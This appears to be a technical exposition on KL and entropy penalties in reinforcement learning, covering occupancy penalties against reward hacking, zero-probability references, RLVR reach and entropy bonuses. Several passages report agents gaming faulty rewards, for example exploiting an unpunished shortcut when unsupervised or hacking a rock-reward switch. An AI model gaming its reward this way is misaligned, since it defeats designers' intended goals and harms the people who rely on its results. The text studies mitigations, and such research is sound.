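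| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Actions, χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| States, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 |
| States, χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| States and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| States and actions, χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

In the pandemic and glucose simulations, the action penalties prevented the worst hacking but did not improve on the base policy. The one apparent improvement, from −12.26 to −12.20, is no larger than the variation between seeds. Every occupancy penalty did better in both simulations.

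The penalty's weight can't have been the problem, since the search covered many weights. More likely, the problem is that an action penalty penalizes an action for being unusual, regardless of where it leads. One glucose agent stayed close to the base policy at each dose, with only a somewhat higher chance of giving slightly less insulin, yet the patient's glucose spent much of its time far outside the healthy range. A weight high enough to prevent this also suppresses equally small dose changes that would have helped. An occupancy penalty can separate the harmful changes from the helpful ones, because only the harmful ones push glucose to levels the base policy rarely produces.

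The advantage is less clear in traffic, where the χ² penalty on states alone did worse than either action penalty, and the results of the KL penalty on states varied so much between seeds that at least one run must have gone badly wrong. In the pandemic simulation, even the best penalty achieved only about a fifth of the improvement available from training on the true reward. The table also overstates how well every penalty would work in practice, because the experimenters picked the best weight using the true reward, which a designer would not have.

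With the language model, action penalties did help. The true reward was 16.8 with KL and 16.9 with χ², against 16.4 for the base policy and 9.2 with no penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the KL divergence between occupancy measures equals the (discounted) sum of the action penalties here, because the state is the text so far, which includes every earlier choice. They expect the two to differ once models hold long conversations and use tools. Whether they do depends on what counts as the state. If it is the full transcript, other people's replies cancel as before and the two remain equal. If it is, say, the contents of a disk, many different transcripts can lead to the same state, and the occupancy penalty can be lower than the sum of the action penalties.

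### When no weight is right

The χ² bound can protect against doing worse than the base policy, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will do better. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested how often an occupancy penalty could favour the intended behaviour. In four gridworlds, they trained a frozen reference policy in a version without the hack, a hacking policy on the faulty reward, and an intended policy on the true reward. They scored all three by observed reward minus a weight times the divergence from the reference, and checked whether any positive weight put the intended policy first.

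Such a weight must be low enough that the intended policy's gain in observed reward over the frozen one exceeds its penalty, and high enough to cancel the hacking policy's extra reward. It can cancel that reward only if hacking takes the agent further from the reference than the intended behaviour does. The table shows the share of ten seeds in which some weight met both conditions. The experimenters turned the learned action values into policies either by softmax, which makes higher-valued actions more probable, or by taking a random action 5% of the time and the highest-valued one otherwise.

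| Gridworld | Softmax, √χ² | Softmax, KL | 5% random, √χ² | 5% random, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Absent Supervisor | 100% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Tomato Watering | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attempt in Rocks and Diamonds failed. A diamond there is worth 1 and a rock −1, but a switch makes each rock appear to be worth 10. A weight large enough to offset that false reward probably also offsets the smaller gain from collecting diamonds. In Absent Supervisor, where the hack is a forbidden shortcut that goes unpunished when nobody is watching, the softmax policies always passed.

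The zeros come from a narrow test. Opryshko and colleagues trained no agent with the penalty, and such training might have found a fourth policy that beat the frozen one without hacking. They also did not test action penalties, so their results don't support returning to them. The choice of reference probably explains part of the contrast with the earlier tomato experiment, where occupancy penalties did well. In that experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues trained their base policy on the true reward and added 10% random actions, so the intended behaviour was already close to the reference. Opryshko and colleagues' frozen policies had learned in a different version of the world and could be much further from the intended behaviour.

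### What it takes to compare states

A penalty on actions is easy to compute because both policies supply their action probabilities directly. In a complicated environment, the designer can't directly compute how often a policy visits each state, so a penalty on visited states requires running both policies and estimating the ratio of their occupancies from samples.

Laidlaw and colleagues do this with a discriminator, a second neural network that learns to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the base policy's. Given equal numbers of samples from each, the odds that a sample came from the agent equal μ/μ₀, so a perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of this ratio. The algorithm gathers new runs from both policies, updates the discriminator, uses its output to compute a penalty, subtracts that penalty from the reward, and updates the agent. Large ratios made training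 unstable, and without a cap on the penalty, numerical errors stopped it.

The estimates are least reliable in states that the base policy never visits, where the penalty matters most. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that agents trained this way still entered such states. In theory the penalty there should be enormous, but the discriminator had received too few updates for its estimates to reflect this. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced the time agents spent in those states. The guaranteed bound on the error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data.

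Liu and colleagues also replace the bound with the exact worst case over all true rewards that have the assumed correlation with the proxy. This raises the guaranteed gain in the earlier numerical example from 0.25 to 0.28 standard deviations. Their agents had better worst-case rewards than agents trained with the original penalty. However, someone must still choose r, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to do so while the true reward is hidden.

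State comparisons can also penalize an agent for changes it did not cause. The environment's transition probabilities cancel out of the trajectory cost only when they are the same for the agent and the reference. *A Variational Perturbative Approach to Planning in Graph-based Markov Decision Processes* (2019) gives the general case, in which their ratio stays in the sum. If the designer recorded the reference's water levels in the tank during a dry month and the agent works in a wet one, the levels will differ even if the agent behaves exactly like the reference, whereas an action penalty would be zero.

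## What the reference rules out: support and absolute continuity

Whether a designer compares actions, transitions or visited states, the reference gives some outcomes a small probability and others none. No reward can offset the penalty for an outcome that has zero probability under the reference, which is why the complaint agent with an inaction reference never issued a refund.

The *support* of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives positive probability. An agent's behaviour π is *absolutely continuous* with respect to a reference p if π gives no probability to any outcome that has zero probability under p. Otherwise, KL(π||p) is infinite. Each outcome x contributes π(x) ln(π(x)/p(x)) to the divergence. If the agent does something 1% of the time, this term is 0.09 nats when the reference does it once in a million times, and 0.23 nats when the reference does it once in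 a trillion times. The term grows slowly as p(x) falls, but without limit, and it is infinite when p(x) = 0. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states as the standard convention that KL is infinite when absolute continuity fails, both for single choices and for every step of a run.

The condition lets an agent drop something that the reference does, but not add something that the reference never does. In Todorov's model, the agent can therefore never make a transition that has zero passive probability.

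If the reference gives a transition zero probability, the agent can't make that transition, but it may still be able to reach the same state by another route. For example, if the reference never moves directly from A to C but sometimes moves from A to B and from B to C, the agent can reach C through B. A state is out of reach only if the reference blocks every route to it.

### Control only where there is noise

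A reference with no randomness allows no control, because if the passive dynamics lead from each state to exactly one next state, any other transition has an infinite cost. In *Actor-Critic for Linearly-Solvable Continuous MDP with Partially Known Dynamics*, Nishi, James and colleagues (2017) used Todorov's framework to merge a simulated car into motorway traffic. They note that a system that is deterministic without control stays deterministic with it, but they consider this a minor restriction in robotics, where noise is everywhere. It matters more in a simulator, where a satellite may coast along an exactly computed orbit. With that orbit as the reference, firing a thruster has an infinite cost. Similarly, if a reference policy always picks the same action in a given state, every other action there has an infinite cost.

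Path-integral control, the version for continuous space and time, builds the restriction into its equation of motion. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, write it as

dx = a(x) dt + B(x)(u dt + σ dω).

Here a(x) is how the state x drifts by itself, u is the control, dω is random noise and σ is the size of the noise. B(x) determines which parts of the state the control can move. It also multiplies the noise, so control can push the state only in directions in which noise already pushes it. In a typical model of a car, both act on the speed, and the position changes only as a result. A controller that could shift the car a metre sideways in an instant would need a reference in which noise sometimes did the same.

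The noise also determines the penalty on control, which is λu²/(2σ²) per unit of time, where σ² is the noise variance and the designer chooses only the constant λ. In Nishi and colleagues' version, each part of the state has its own noise level, so the noise also sets the relative penalties on different controls. If two thrusters burn the same amount of fuel for a given push, but σ is ten times as large for one as for the other, the penalty for that push is 100 times as large through the quieter thruster. As the quieter thruster's noise shrinks to zero, its penalty goes to infinity.

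Ito and Kashima (2022), in *Kullback-Leibler control for discrete-time nonlinear systems on continuous spaces*, also point out that a real controller cannot freely choose the distribution over next states within the reference's support, as Todorov's controller can. It chooses an input, and noise is then added. Even in a simple linear system with Gaussian noise, it can move the mean of the next state but cannot narrow its spread. To produce the tilted distribution exactly, it would have to know the noise before choosing its input.

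They fix this by replacing the zero-input reference with the same system driven by random inputs, on the condition that the controller could apply any of those inputs itself. Tilting then gives a policy that a real controller can carry out, and even a system with no noise of its own becomes controllable. But any rule that picks one definite input in each state, including always applying zero input, now has an infinite control cost, because a continuous distribution gives zero probability to any single value.

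### Catastrophes and rescues

A control cost protects most strongly against a bad outcome when the reference gives that outcome zero probability. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study agents with flawed rewards whose designers try to contain them with a KL penalty. They observe that if a bad outcome is impossible under the reference, it remains impossible under any policy with a finite KL divergence from the reference. This holds for every reward function and every positive β, however well the agent optimises.

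A zero probability in the reference can also rule out an action that would prevent an accident. Suppose the designer of the water-tank controller builds the reference from ten years of operators' logs, using the frequency of each action as its probability. The tank never came close to overflowing in those years, so nobody opened the emergency spillway, and the reference gives that action a probability of zero. When the tank is about to overflow, the agent cannot open the spillway, however large the reward for doing so. An action may be missing from the logs because the operators would have refused to take it or because they never needed it, and the control cost is the same in both cases. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a related drawback, that a penalty strict enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could also limit what a superhuman system achieves.

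The guarantee also depends on exact zeros, which a learned reference may not have. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, and a model trained to imitate that person gives it a probability of 1%. The model is a good imitation: the KL divergence of the person from the model is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the model has no control cost at all. Yet its KL divergence from the person is infinite, because one time in a hundred it does something that the person never would. Cohen and colleagues use a case of this kind to prove that an agent can be arbitrarily close to an imitation, and the person arbitrarily close to it too, while the agent is infinitely far from the person. (They propose a "pessimistic" imitator that keeps such zeros, at the price of sometimes having to ask for help.)

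### Replacing zeros with small probabilities

The usual fix for unwanted zeros is to give every outcome at least a small probability ε. Todorov does this in his embedding of ordinary decision problems, which requires all actions in a state to have the same possible next states. If one action can't reach a state that another can, he replaces the zero with a small number and renormalises.

If ε is one in a million, an agent that takes a formerly forbidden action with certainty is charged 13.8 nats, so doing this is worthwhile if the reward advantage is above 13.8β. But the best policy randomizes over actions, so the agent sometimes takes the action even when the advantage is smaller. The table shows how often it takes the action when all its other actions are equally good.

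| Reward advantage | How often the agent takes the action |
|---|---|
| 5β | 0.015% |
| 10β | 2.2% |
| 13.8β | 50% |
| 20β | 99.8% |

A smaller ε helps only a little, since the penalty grows with the logarithm of 1/ε. Reducing ε from one in a million to one in a trillion only doubles the penalty, to 27.6 nats. A faulty reward can easily grow faster than a designer can raise the penalty by shrinking ε. To cancel a reward advantage of 1,000β, ε would have to be about 10⁻⁴³⁴, which is too small to store as an ordinary floating-point number.

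The penalty is also lower than 13.8 nats if the agent has several ways to do the forbidden thing. If 100,000 different actions would all cause the same disaster and the reference gives each a probability of one in a million, their total probability is 10%, and an agent that picks among them at random incurs a penalty of only 2.3 nats. Time has a similar effect. Over 1,000 steps, a reference with a one-in-a-million chance per step takes the action in about one in a thousand runs. An agent that needs to take the action at some point, but can do so at any step, can pick the step at random and incur a penalty of 6.9 nats.

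A designer could instead give a small probability ε to useful emergency actions and keep dangerous ones at zero. This would allow the emergency actions and still rule out the dangerous ones, provided someone can tell in advance which are which. But a designer who could list the dangerous actions could simply remove them from the agent's options, and would not need a control cost to forbid them.

### Other measures of distance

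The infinite price comes from KL divergence, and other measures treat zeros differently. Dvijotham and Todorov generalise the control cost to the Rényi divergences, a family with one adjustable parameter α. With p for the reference and π for the agent, they define the cost as

D = ln( Σ p(x)^α π(x)^(1−α) ) / (α(α − 1)).

As α approaches 0, this becomes the usual KL(π||p), and as it approaches 1, it becomes KL(p||π). α also sets the agent's attitude to risk, since a positive α penalises variation in cost from run to run. In one simulation, low-cost positions lay near the tops of two hills. A controller with α = 0.1 kept to the shorter, broader hill, where a small disturbance was less likely to push it off. A controller with α = −0.1 chose the taller, steeper hill.

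The rule about support changes with α:

| Value of α | What the agent must do for the cost to be finite |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Stay within the reference's support |
| Between 0 and 1 | Share at least one outcome with the reference |
| 1 or above | Keep some probability on everything the reference does |

For any positive α, then, the agent may do things that the reference never does. In Dvijotham and Todorov's framework it still has no reason to, because they prove that the best behaviour is the passive dynamics tilted by exp(−v) for every α, and tilting cannot lift a zero. The simplest case is a reference that always leads to one state, with future cost v₀. Let the agent move with probability q to a state the reference never reaches, with future cost v₁. The Rényi cost of this is −ln(1 − q)/α, which is finite as long as q is below 1. Adding the future cost, which this framework averages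 in a risk-averse way, gives a total of

(1/α) ln[ exp(αv₀) + (q/(1 − q)) exp(αv₁) ].

This is more than v₀ for every q above zero, however good the new state is. The result depends on the risk-averse averaging. If a designer combined the same control cost with an ordinary expected reward, a large reward would lead the agent to make the forbidden move. With α at 0.5, β at 1 and a reward advantage of 10, it would do so 80% of the time.

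Total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event, never becomes infinite. Moving 5% of the agent's probability from one action to another increases the distance by at most 0.05, even if the reference never takes the second action. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that maximises its value while staying within a fixed total variation distance of the reference. They prove that any action it takes more often than the reference does must be optimal according to its reward. Since moving probability away from the reference adds the same distance whichever action receives it, the agent gains most by moving all it can to the best action. Tilting, by contrast, also makes good but suboptimal actions more likely.

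This is a serious weakness when the reward is faulty. If the reward is highest for a catastrophe, an agent with a total variation budget of 0.05 can cause that catastrophe 5% of the time, even if the reference is a trustworthy person who would never cause it. Cohen and colleagues therefore prefer KL divergence for safety, despite its other problems.

A third alternative makes zero probabilities reversible. In *The Bayesian Learning Rule Beyond KL Geometry*, Sklaviadis, Lin and colleagues (2026) encounter the same infinite KL divergence in statistics, where the reference is a prior over a model's parameters. They replace KL divergence with Fenchel–Young discrepancies, which start from a score for each outcome instead of a probability. In one version, outcomes that score below a threshold have zero probability, but strong enough evidence can raise their scores above it. They tested the method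 on training neural networks, with no agent involved. Applied to control, it would let the tank controller open the spillway in a real emergency, but a large enough faulty reward could also make a ruled-out catastrophe possible again.

### Language models have full support but limited reach

At each token, a language model turns numerical scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them, so every token, and therefore every finite text, has positive probability. With a base model as the reference, absolute continuity therefore rules out nothing unless someone blocks particular tokens or discards the unlikely ones during sampling.

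In practice, though, many texts are out of reach because they are too improbable for sampling to find. This matters for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train models on mathematics and programming. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts. Raising that to near certainty would incur a control penalty of at most 11.5 nats, equivalent to a reward of 0.115 if β is 0.01, which is far less than a reward of 1 for a correct answer. But training must find a solution before the penalty becomes relevant, and with eight attempts, a typical number, the chance of even one success is 0.008%.

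*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) measures this practical reach. It defines a model's *empirical support* as the questions the model answers correctly at least once in a fixed number of samples, and sorts questions by whether the base model, the trained model, both or neither succeeded. The main comparison covers six trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on questions from mathematics, science, programming, logic and general knowledge. The models were sampled 4,096 or 8,192 times on each mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 times on most of the others.

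| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Training made every model more reliable on a single attempt, but each lost more questions than it gained. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of problems at the first attempt and its base model 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved all of them. On a task of counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% on one attempt and the base model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts the base model had solved 40% and ProRL only 30%. There were also gains, such as on graphs with 20 vertices, where ProRL solved every problem within eight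 attempts, while the base model had solved only 90% after 4,096.

These counts depend on the number of samples. If a model fails 8,192 times in a row, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 1 in 2,700. The base model may therefore have been able to solve some of the "gained" questions already. It may also never have properly solved some of the "lost" ones, because often only the final answer is checked. Answers in the AIME, one of the math competitions in the test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would almost certainly produce the right one in 8,192 tries. Training makes a model's answers less varied, so it gets fewer questions right by luck.

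The control cost itself does not explain the losses. Wu and colleagues show that tilting by a right-or-wrong reward multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, which is at least one. With a reward of 1 and β at 0.1, a success rate of one in a million would rise to 2.2%. An agent that reached the exact optimum would therefore solve at least as many questions as its base model when both are given the same number of attempts.

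The more likely cause is that the model learns only from the answers it samples during training. Wu and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model in two ways on the same dataset. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates supplied solutions, gained at least as many questions as it lost on all six mathematics benchmarks. DAPO, a reinforcement learning method whose standard form has no KL penalty, lost more than it gained on four of them. On the Minerva benchmark, fine-tuning gained 28 questions and lost 18, while DAPO gained 12 and lost 34.

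### Whether training goes beyond the base model

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve new problems, and it helps to explain why the total number of solvable problems still falls. The study followed a 7-billion-parameter model through 20 passes over a set of mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem in each pass. A substantial share of the problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable.

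They attribute the losses to wasted training. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 is practically 100%. More training on that problem cannot add to what the model can solve, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already samples most often. Most of the training went to problems of this kind. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% for a single attempt and fell from 75.2% to 70.6% for 256 attempts.

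When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, accuracy over 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is surprising because *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning learns little from a batch of failures, which contains no successful solution to reinforce. Presumably the gain came from making the sampled wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for all other answers, including correct ones the model had rarely produced.

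How far training can go still depends on where the base model starts. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses a simplified model that has to choose the right subtask at each step. If the base model chooses correctly often enough, training makes the correct choice more and more likely. Otherwise, training can settle on a wrong method even though the base model gave the right one a positive probability, because wrong steps sometimes lead to a correct final answer and earn the reward.

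A control cost can reduce the losses if the designer applies it selectively. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that they occur mainly on problems that the base model rarely solves, where a small batch of attempts often contains no success. Its method trains normally on problems that the base model solves often enough and keeps the model close to the base distribution on the risky ones. In a test with 3,000 problems, ordinary training lost some of the rarely solved problems, while the selective method preserved their correct solutions.

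## Uniform references and maximum entropy

A uniform reference rules out none of the available actions. Many reinforcement learning methods use one without calling it a reference, because they describe the control cost as a bonus for *entropy*. The entropy of a policy is H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a). It is zero when the agent always takes the same action and reaches its maximum, ln n, when the agent picks among n actions with equal probability. Writing U for the uniform reference,

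KL(π||U) = Σ π(a) ln( π(a) / (1/n) ) = ln n − H(π).

Rewarding the agent with β for each nat of entropy is therefore the same as penalizing it by β for each nat of divergence from U, apart from the constant β ln n. With the uniform reference, the complaint agent's best policy has an entropy of 0.83 nats and a control cost of 0.27 nats, which add up to ln 3, or 1.10 nats.

At each state, an entropy bonus equals the log of the number of available actions minus the KL divergence from the uniform reference. The log term can be ignored only if the agent's choices cannot change its total over an episode. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) gives an example in which an agent can either finish at once or first pass through a state with n equally good actions. With an entropy bonus, the agent finishes at once with probability 1/(n + 1), or 10%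 of the time if n is 9. The only reward for the detour is the entropy of a random choice among the nine actions. A KL cost against the uniform reference gives no reward for that choice, so the agent would take each route half the time.

The same bonus can stop an agent from reaching its goal. Mohammadpour and colleagues tested soft Q-learning, a method with an entropy bonus, on grids of increasing dimension, with a penalty of 1 for every step before the goal and β at 0.4. The time to reach the goal became very large above six dimensions. In seven dimensions the agent has 14 possible moves, so moving at random gives a bonus of 0.4 × ln 14, or 1.06 per step, which is more than the step penalty. A KL penalty is never negative, so it cannot reward an agent for wandering. But it has a different bias, because it penalizes a definite choice by 0.69 nats in a state with two actions and by 6.91 in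 a state with a thousand.

Mohammadpour and colleagues correct this by dividing β by ln n in each state, so that the largest possible bonus is the same everywhere. In a drug-design task, where an agent builds molecules from fragments, ordinary soft Q-learning favoured states with many possible next fragments. The corrected version found molecules with higher median rewards.

### Soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic

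Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, introduced soft Q-learning for problems with continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints. For a finite list of actions, the method gives each state the value

V(s) = β ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)/β),

and the best policy is exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β), which is tilting with a uniform reference. V is a "soft" maximum. If two actions are each worth 1 and β is 1, the state is worth 1.69, because the agent also earns entropy by alternating between them. As β approaches zero, V approaches the ordinary maximum. The agent plans for entropy as well as reward, so it may give up some reward now to reach a state with several good options later.

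With continuous actions the sum becomes an integral, and drawing actions from the resulting policy is hard. Soft Q-learning trains a second neural network to turn random noise into approximately the right distribution of actions.

*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a critic and an actor. The critic estimates Q from stored experience, and the actor adjusts the policy to reduce its KL divergence from the distribution proportional to exp(Q/β). SAC also adjusts β, raising it when the policy's average entropy is below a target and lowering it when the entropy is above the target. Otherwise, the designer would have to tune β for each task, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

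SAC trained a small four-legged robot to walk in about two hours, over roughly 400 attempts, with no simulation beforehand. The robot trained only on flat ground but could then climb a slope, push through wooden blocks and walk down steps. The SAC paper credits the entropy bonus for this, though the experiment did not compare the robot with one trained without the bonus.

### Exploration, robustness and ignorance

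An entropy bonus keeps a learning agent from settling on the first thing that works. If several actions look equally good, the agent keeps trying all of them, and it gradually abandons those that look clearly worse. In experiments with soft Q-learning, a policy trained this way was also a better starting point for learning new skills, because it had learned several ways of doing a task. For example, a robot that can move forward in many ways can specialise in running more easily than one that knows a single gait.

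Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that maximising reward plus entropy also maximises a lower bound on how well the agent does under certain disturbances to the rewards and the environment's dynamics.

Charging control against the uniform reference U protects an agent against certain disturbances to its reward. Suppose the agent makes a single choice among n actions, and an adversary who knows its policy π can subtract β ln(n q(a)) from the reward of each action a, where q is any probability distribution over the actions. The most damaging q is π itself, which reduces the agent's expected reward by β KL(π||U). With three actions, an agent that always takes the same one can lose 1.10β, while one that acts uniformly loses nothing. The same algebra works for any other reference p, with q(a)/p(a) in place of n q(a), so the choice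 of reference only determines which disturbances the agent is protected against.

A third argument is that someone who knows nothing about the actions has no reason to favour any of them. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, model a decision as a process that uses resources to reduce uncertainty gradually. They prove that the uniform distribution is the most uncertain starting point under every measure in a broad class. But they consider a uniform starting point artificial for a decision-maker who has faced similar choices before. Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, likewise treat the uniform reference in SAC as one option among several, and cite methods that learn the reference from earlier tasks.

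The bonus hurts performance when a task demands precision. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows that it can make agents fail at control problems that methods without it can learn. Suppose that only one of 100 steering angles keeps a car on a narrow bridge, and that this angle is worth 3 more than each of the others. With β at 1, the agent chooses it only 17% of the time, because the 99 bad angles together outweigh it. A smaller β would help on the bridge but would reduce exploration everywhere else.

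### Counting the same action twice

The argument from ignorance relies on the list of actions being neutral. Suppose an agent has two equally good options, and the designer's list contains one of them three times under different names. The agent sees four equally good actions and gives each a probability of 1/4, so it picks the repeated option three-quarters of the time. An agent without a control cost has no such bias, since repeating an action does not make it better.

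In the complaint example, the shop might have ten refund templates that differ only in their wording, or ten versions of the standard reply. With the same rewards as before and β at 1, a uniform reference over the longer list gives these results:

| Actions on the list | Silence | Reply | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ten versions of the reply | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
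| Ten refund templates | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

Under a uniform reference, listing an action ten times instead of once has the same effect as adding β ln 10 to its reward, or 2.30 when β = 1. Whoever writes the templates can therefore change the shop's refund policy without changing the reward or knowing that the agent has a reference.

Dividing β by ln n does not solve this problem. Equally good actions get equal probabilities at any β, so the agent with two options still picks the repeated one three times in four. The division makes matters worse for the complaint agent. If β falls in proportion to 1/ln n as the list grows from three actions to twelve, the refund probability rises from 0.95 to 0.99, because the agent follows the reward more closely and still counts the refund ten times.

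### Changing the units or the coordinates

Continuous actions raise the same difficulty, since an agent that chooses a number can describe it in different coordinates. If y = f(x) is a new description of an action x, and f is smooth and one-to-one, then

H(y) = H(x) + E[ ln |f′(x)| ].

Measuring an acceleration in feet per minute squared instead of metres per second squared multiplies every number by about 11,800, which adds 9.38 nats to the entropy even though the agent does the same thing. This constant does not affect the best policy when β and the length of the run are fixed, but it matters if the agent can prolong the run, because the agent then collects the extra entropy at every step.

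Units also matter when a program adjusts β to meet an entropy target. SAC's usual target is minus the number of controls, or −1 nat for a single control (entropy can be negative for continuous quantities). If that control ranges from −0.005 to 0.005, even a uniform policy has an entropy of ln 0.01, or −4.6 nats. No policy can meet the target, so β keeps rising and the reward eventually has almost no effect on the policy. Mohammadpour and colleagues observed this failure in simulated control tasks. They propose setting the target a fixed fraction of the way from the entropy of a nearly deterministic policy to that of a uniform one, with both measured in the designer's units.

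A nonlinear change of coordinates can alter the best policy even when β and the length of the run are fixed. Suppose an agent plans a 60 km trip and can drive at any constant speed from 30 to 120 km/h. A reference that is uniform over speed assigns probability 2/3 to driving faster than 60 km/h. The designer could instead let the agent choose the duration, from half an hour to two hours. Driving faster than 60 km/h then means choosing a duration under one hour, which has probability 1/3 under a reference that is uniform over duration. If the reward didn't depend on speed or duration, the agent would drive faster than 60 km/h twice as often under the first reference as under the second.

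KL divergence stays the same under a change of coordinates if the designer converts the reference along with the policy, because both densities change by the same factor. But an entropy bonus always uses the uniform distribution in the current coordinates as its reference, so changing the coordinates changes the reference. If the range of actions is unlimited, no uniform distribution exists.

### Rewarding varied results instead of varied actions

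One response to duplicates is to ignore the names of actions and look at their results. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the entropy of the next state, which they call transition entropy. They show that in any state s it equals

Σ π(a|s) [ H(s′|s,a) + KL( P(·|s,a) || P(·|s,π) ) ],

where P(·|s,a) is the distribution of the next state s′ after action a, and P(·|s,π) is its distribution when the agent follows its policy. The first term is the unpredictability of the environment after a given action. The second is low for an action whose results the policy already produces often, and Baram and colleagues use it to measure redundancy. They reward only the second term, because rewarding the first would draw the agent towards actions with unpredictable results, which is undesirable in a controller.

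When every action has one certain result, the second term is −ln of the total probability of all actions that lead to the same place. Suppose the agent with two options, one listed three times, gives each of the four actions a probability of 1/4. An ordinary entropy bonus is 1.39 for every action. The new bonus is 1.39 for the option listed once but only 0.29 for each copy of the other, so the agent shifts probability to the option listed once until it picks each option half the time.

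Calculating this directly would require a model of the environment. Baram and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict which action the agent took from the states before and after it. The classifier cannot distinguish actions that have the same result. The redundancy term is the average of ln(q/π), where q is the classifier's probability for the action taken. Their MinRed SAC algorithm uses this term as its bonus. Their other algorithm, MinRed Q-learning, has no entropy bonus. Instead, when the agent takes an action, the algorithm records the same result for every other action that could plausibly have caused it, according to the classifier, so the agent need not test each equivalent action separately.

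In the first experiment, an agent starts in the bottom right corner of a four-room maze and has 100 steps to reach a goal in the top left. The action set includes up to dozens of copies of "right". With 35 copies, an agent that chooses uniformly among the actions moves right 92% of the time. As the number of copies grew, ordinary SAC stayed near its starting corner and failed to reach the goal, while MinRed SAC still reached it.

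The other tests used standard benchmarks. In several Atari games, the agent chose from all possible pairs of actions instead of single actions, and many pairs had the same effect. An ordinary learning algorithm gained nothing from the longer list, while MinRed Q-learning matched or beat that algorithm in every game, in some by a wide margin. On simulated robots, MinRed SAC improved on SAC when the robot earned no reward until it had travelled a certain distance, but made little difference when the reward was continuous. Correcting for duplicates therefore seems to help mainly when an agent has to explore to find the reward, since a frequent reward can outweigh the bias from duplicates.

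Comparing actions by their results moves the problem from the list of actions to the description of states. If the state includes the text of the shop's last message, ten refund templates lead to ten different states, so none of the templates is redundant. The method also compares results only one step ahead, so two corridors that lead to the same room count as different results even if the choice between them doesn't matter.

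### Dividing one option's probability among its copies

A designer who knows which actions are duplicates can keep the KL penalty and change the reference. Gupta and colleagues note that an entropy bonus cannot favor particular actions, whereas KL divergence from a chosen reference can. In the complaint example, the designer would assign probability 1/3 to silence, 1/3 to the reply, and 1/30 to each of the ten refund templates. Tilting this reference by the rewards then gives a total refund probability of 0.67, the same as with a single refund action.

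This works because the chain rule for KL divergence splits the control cost into two parts:

KL(versions) = KL(options) + Σ π(option) KL(versions within that option).

If all versions of an option are equally good, the agent gains nothing by departing from the reference's division among them, so it keeps that division and the second part of the cost is zero. The problem then reduces to the one without duplicates. Any split of the refund's 1/3, equal or not, would give the same result. If one template is better than the rest, the agent can still favour it, and the usual penalty applies. Gottwald and Braun prove that, among the cost functions they consider, only KL divergence and its multiples split in this way.

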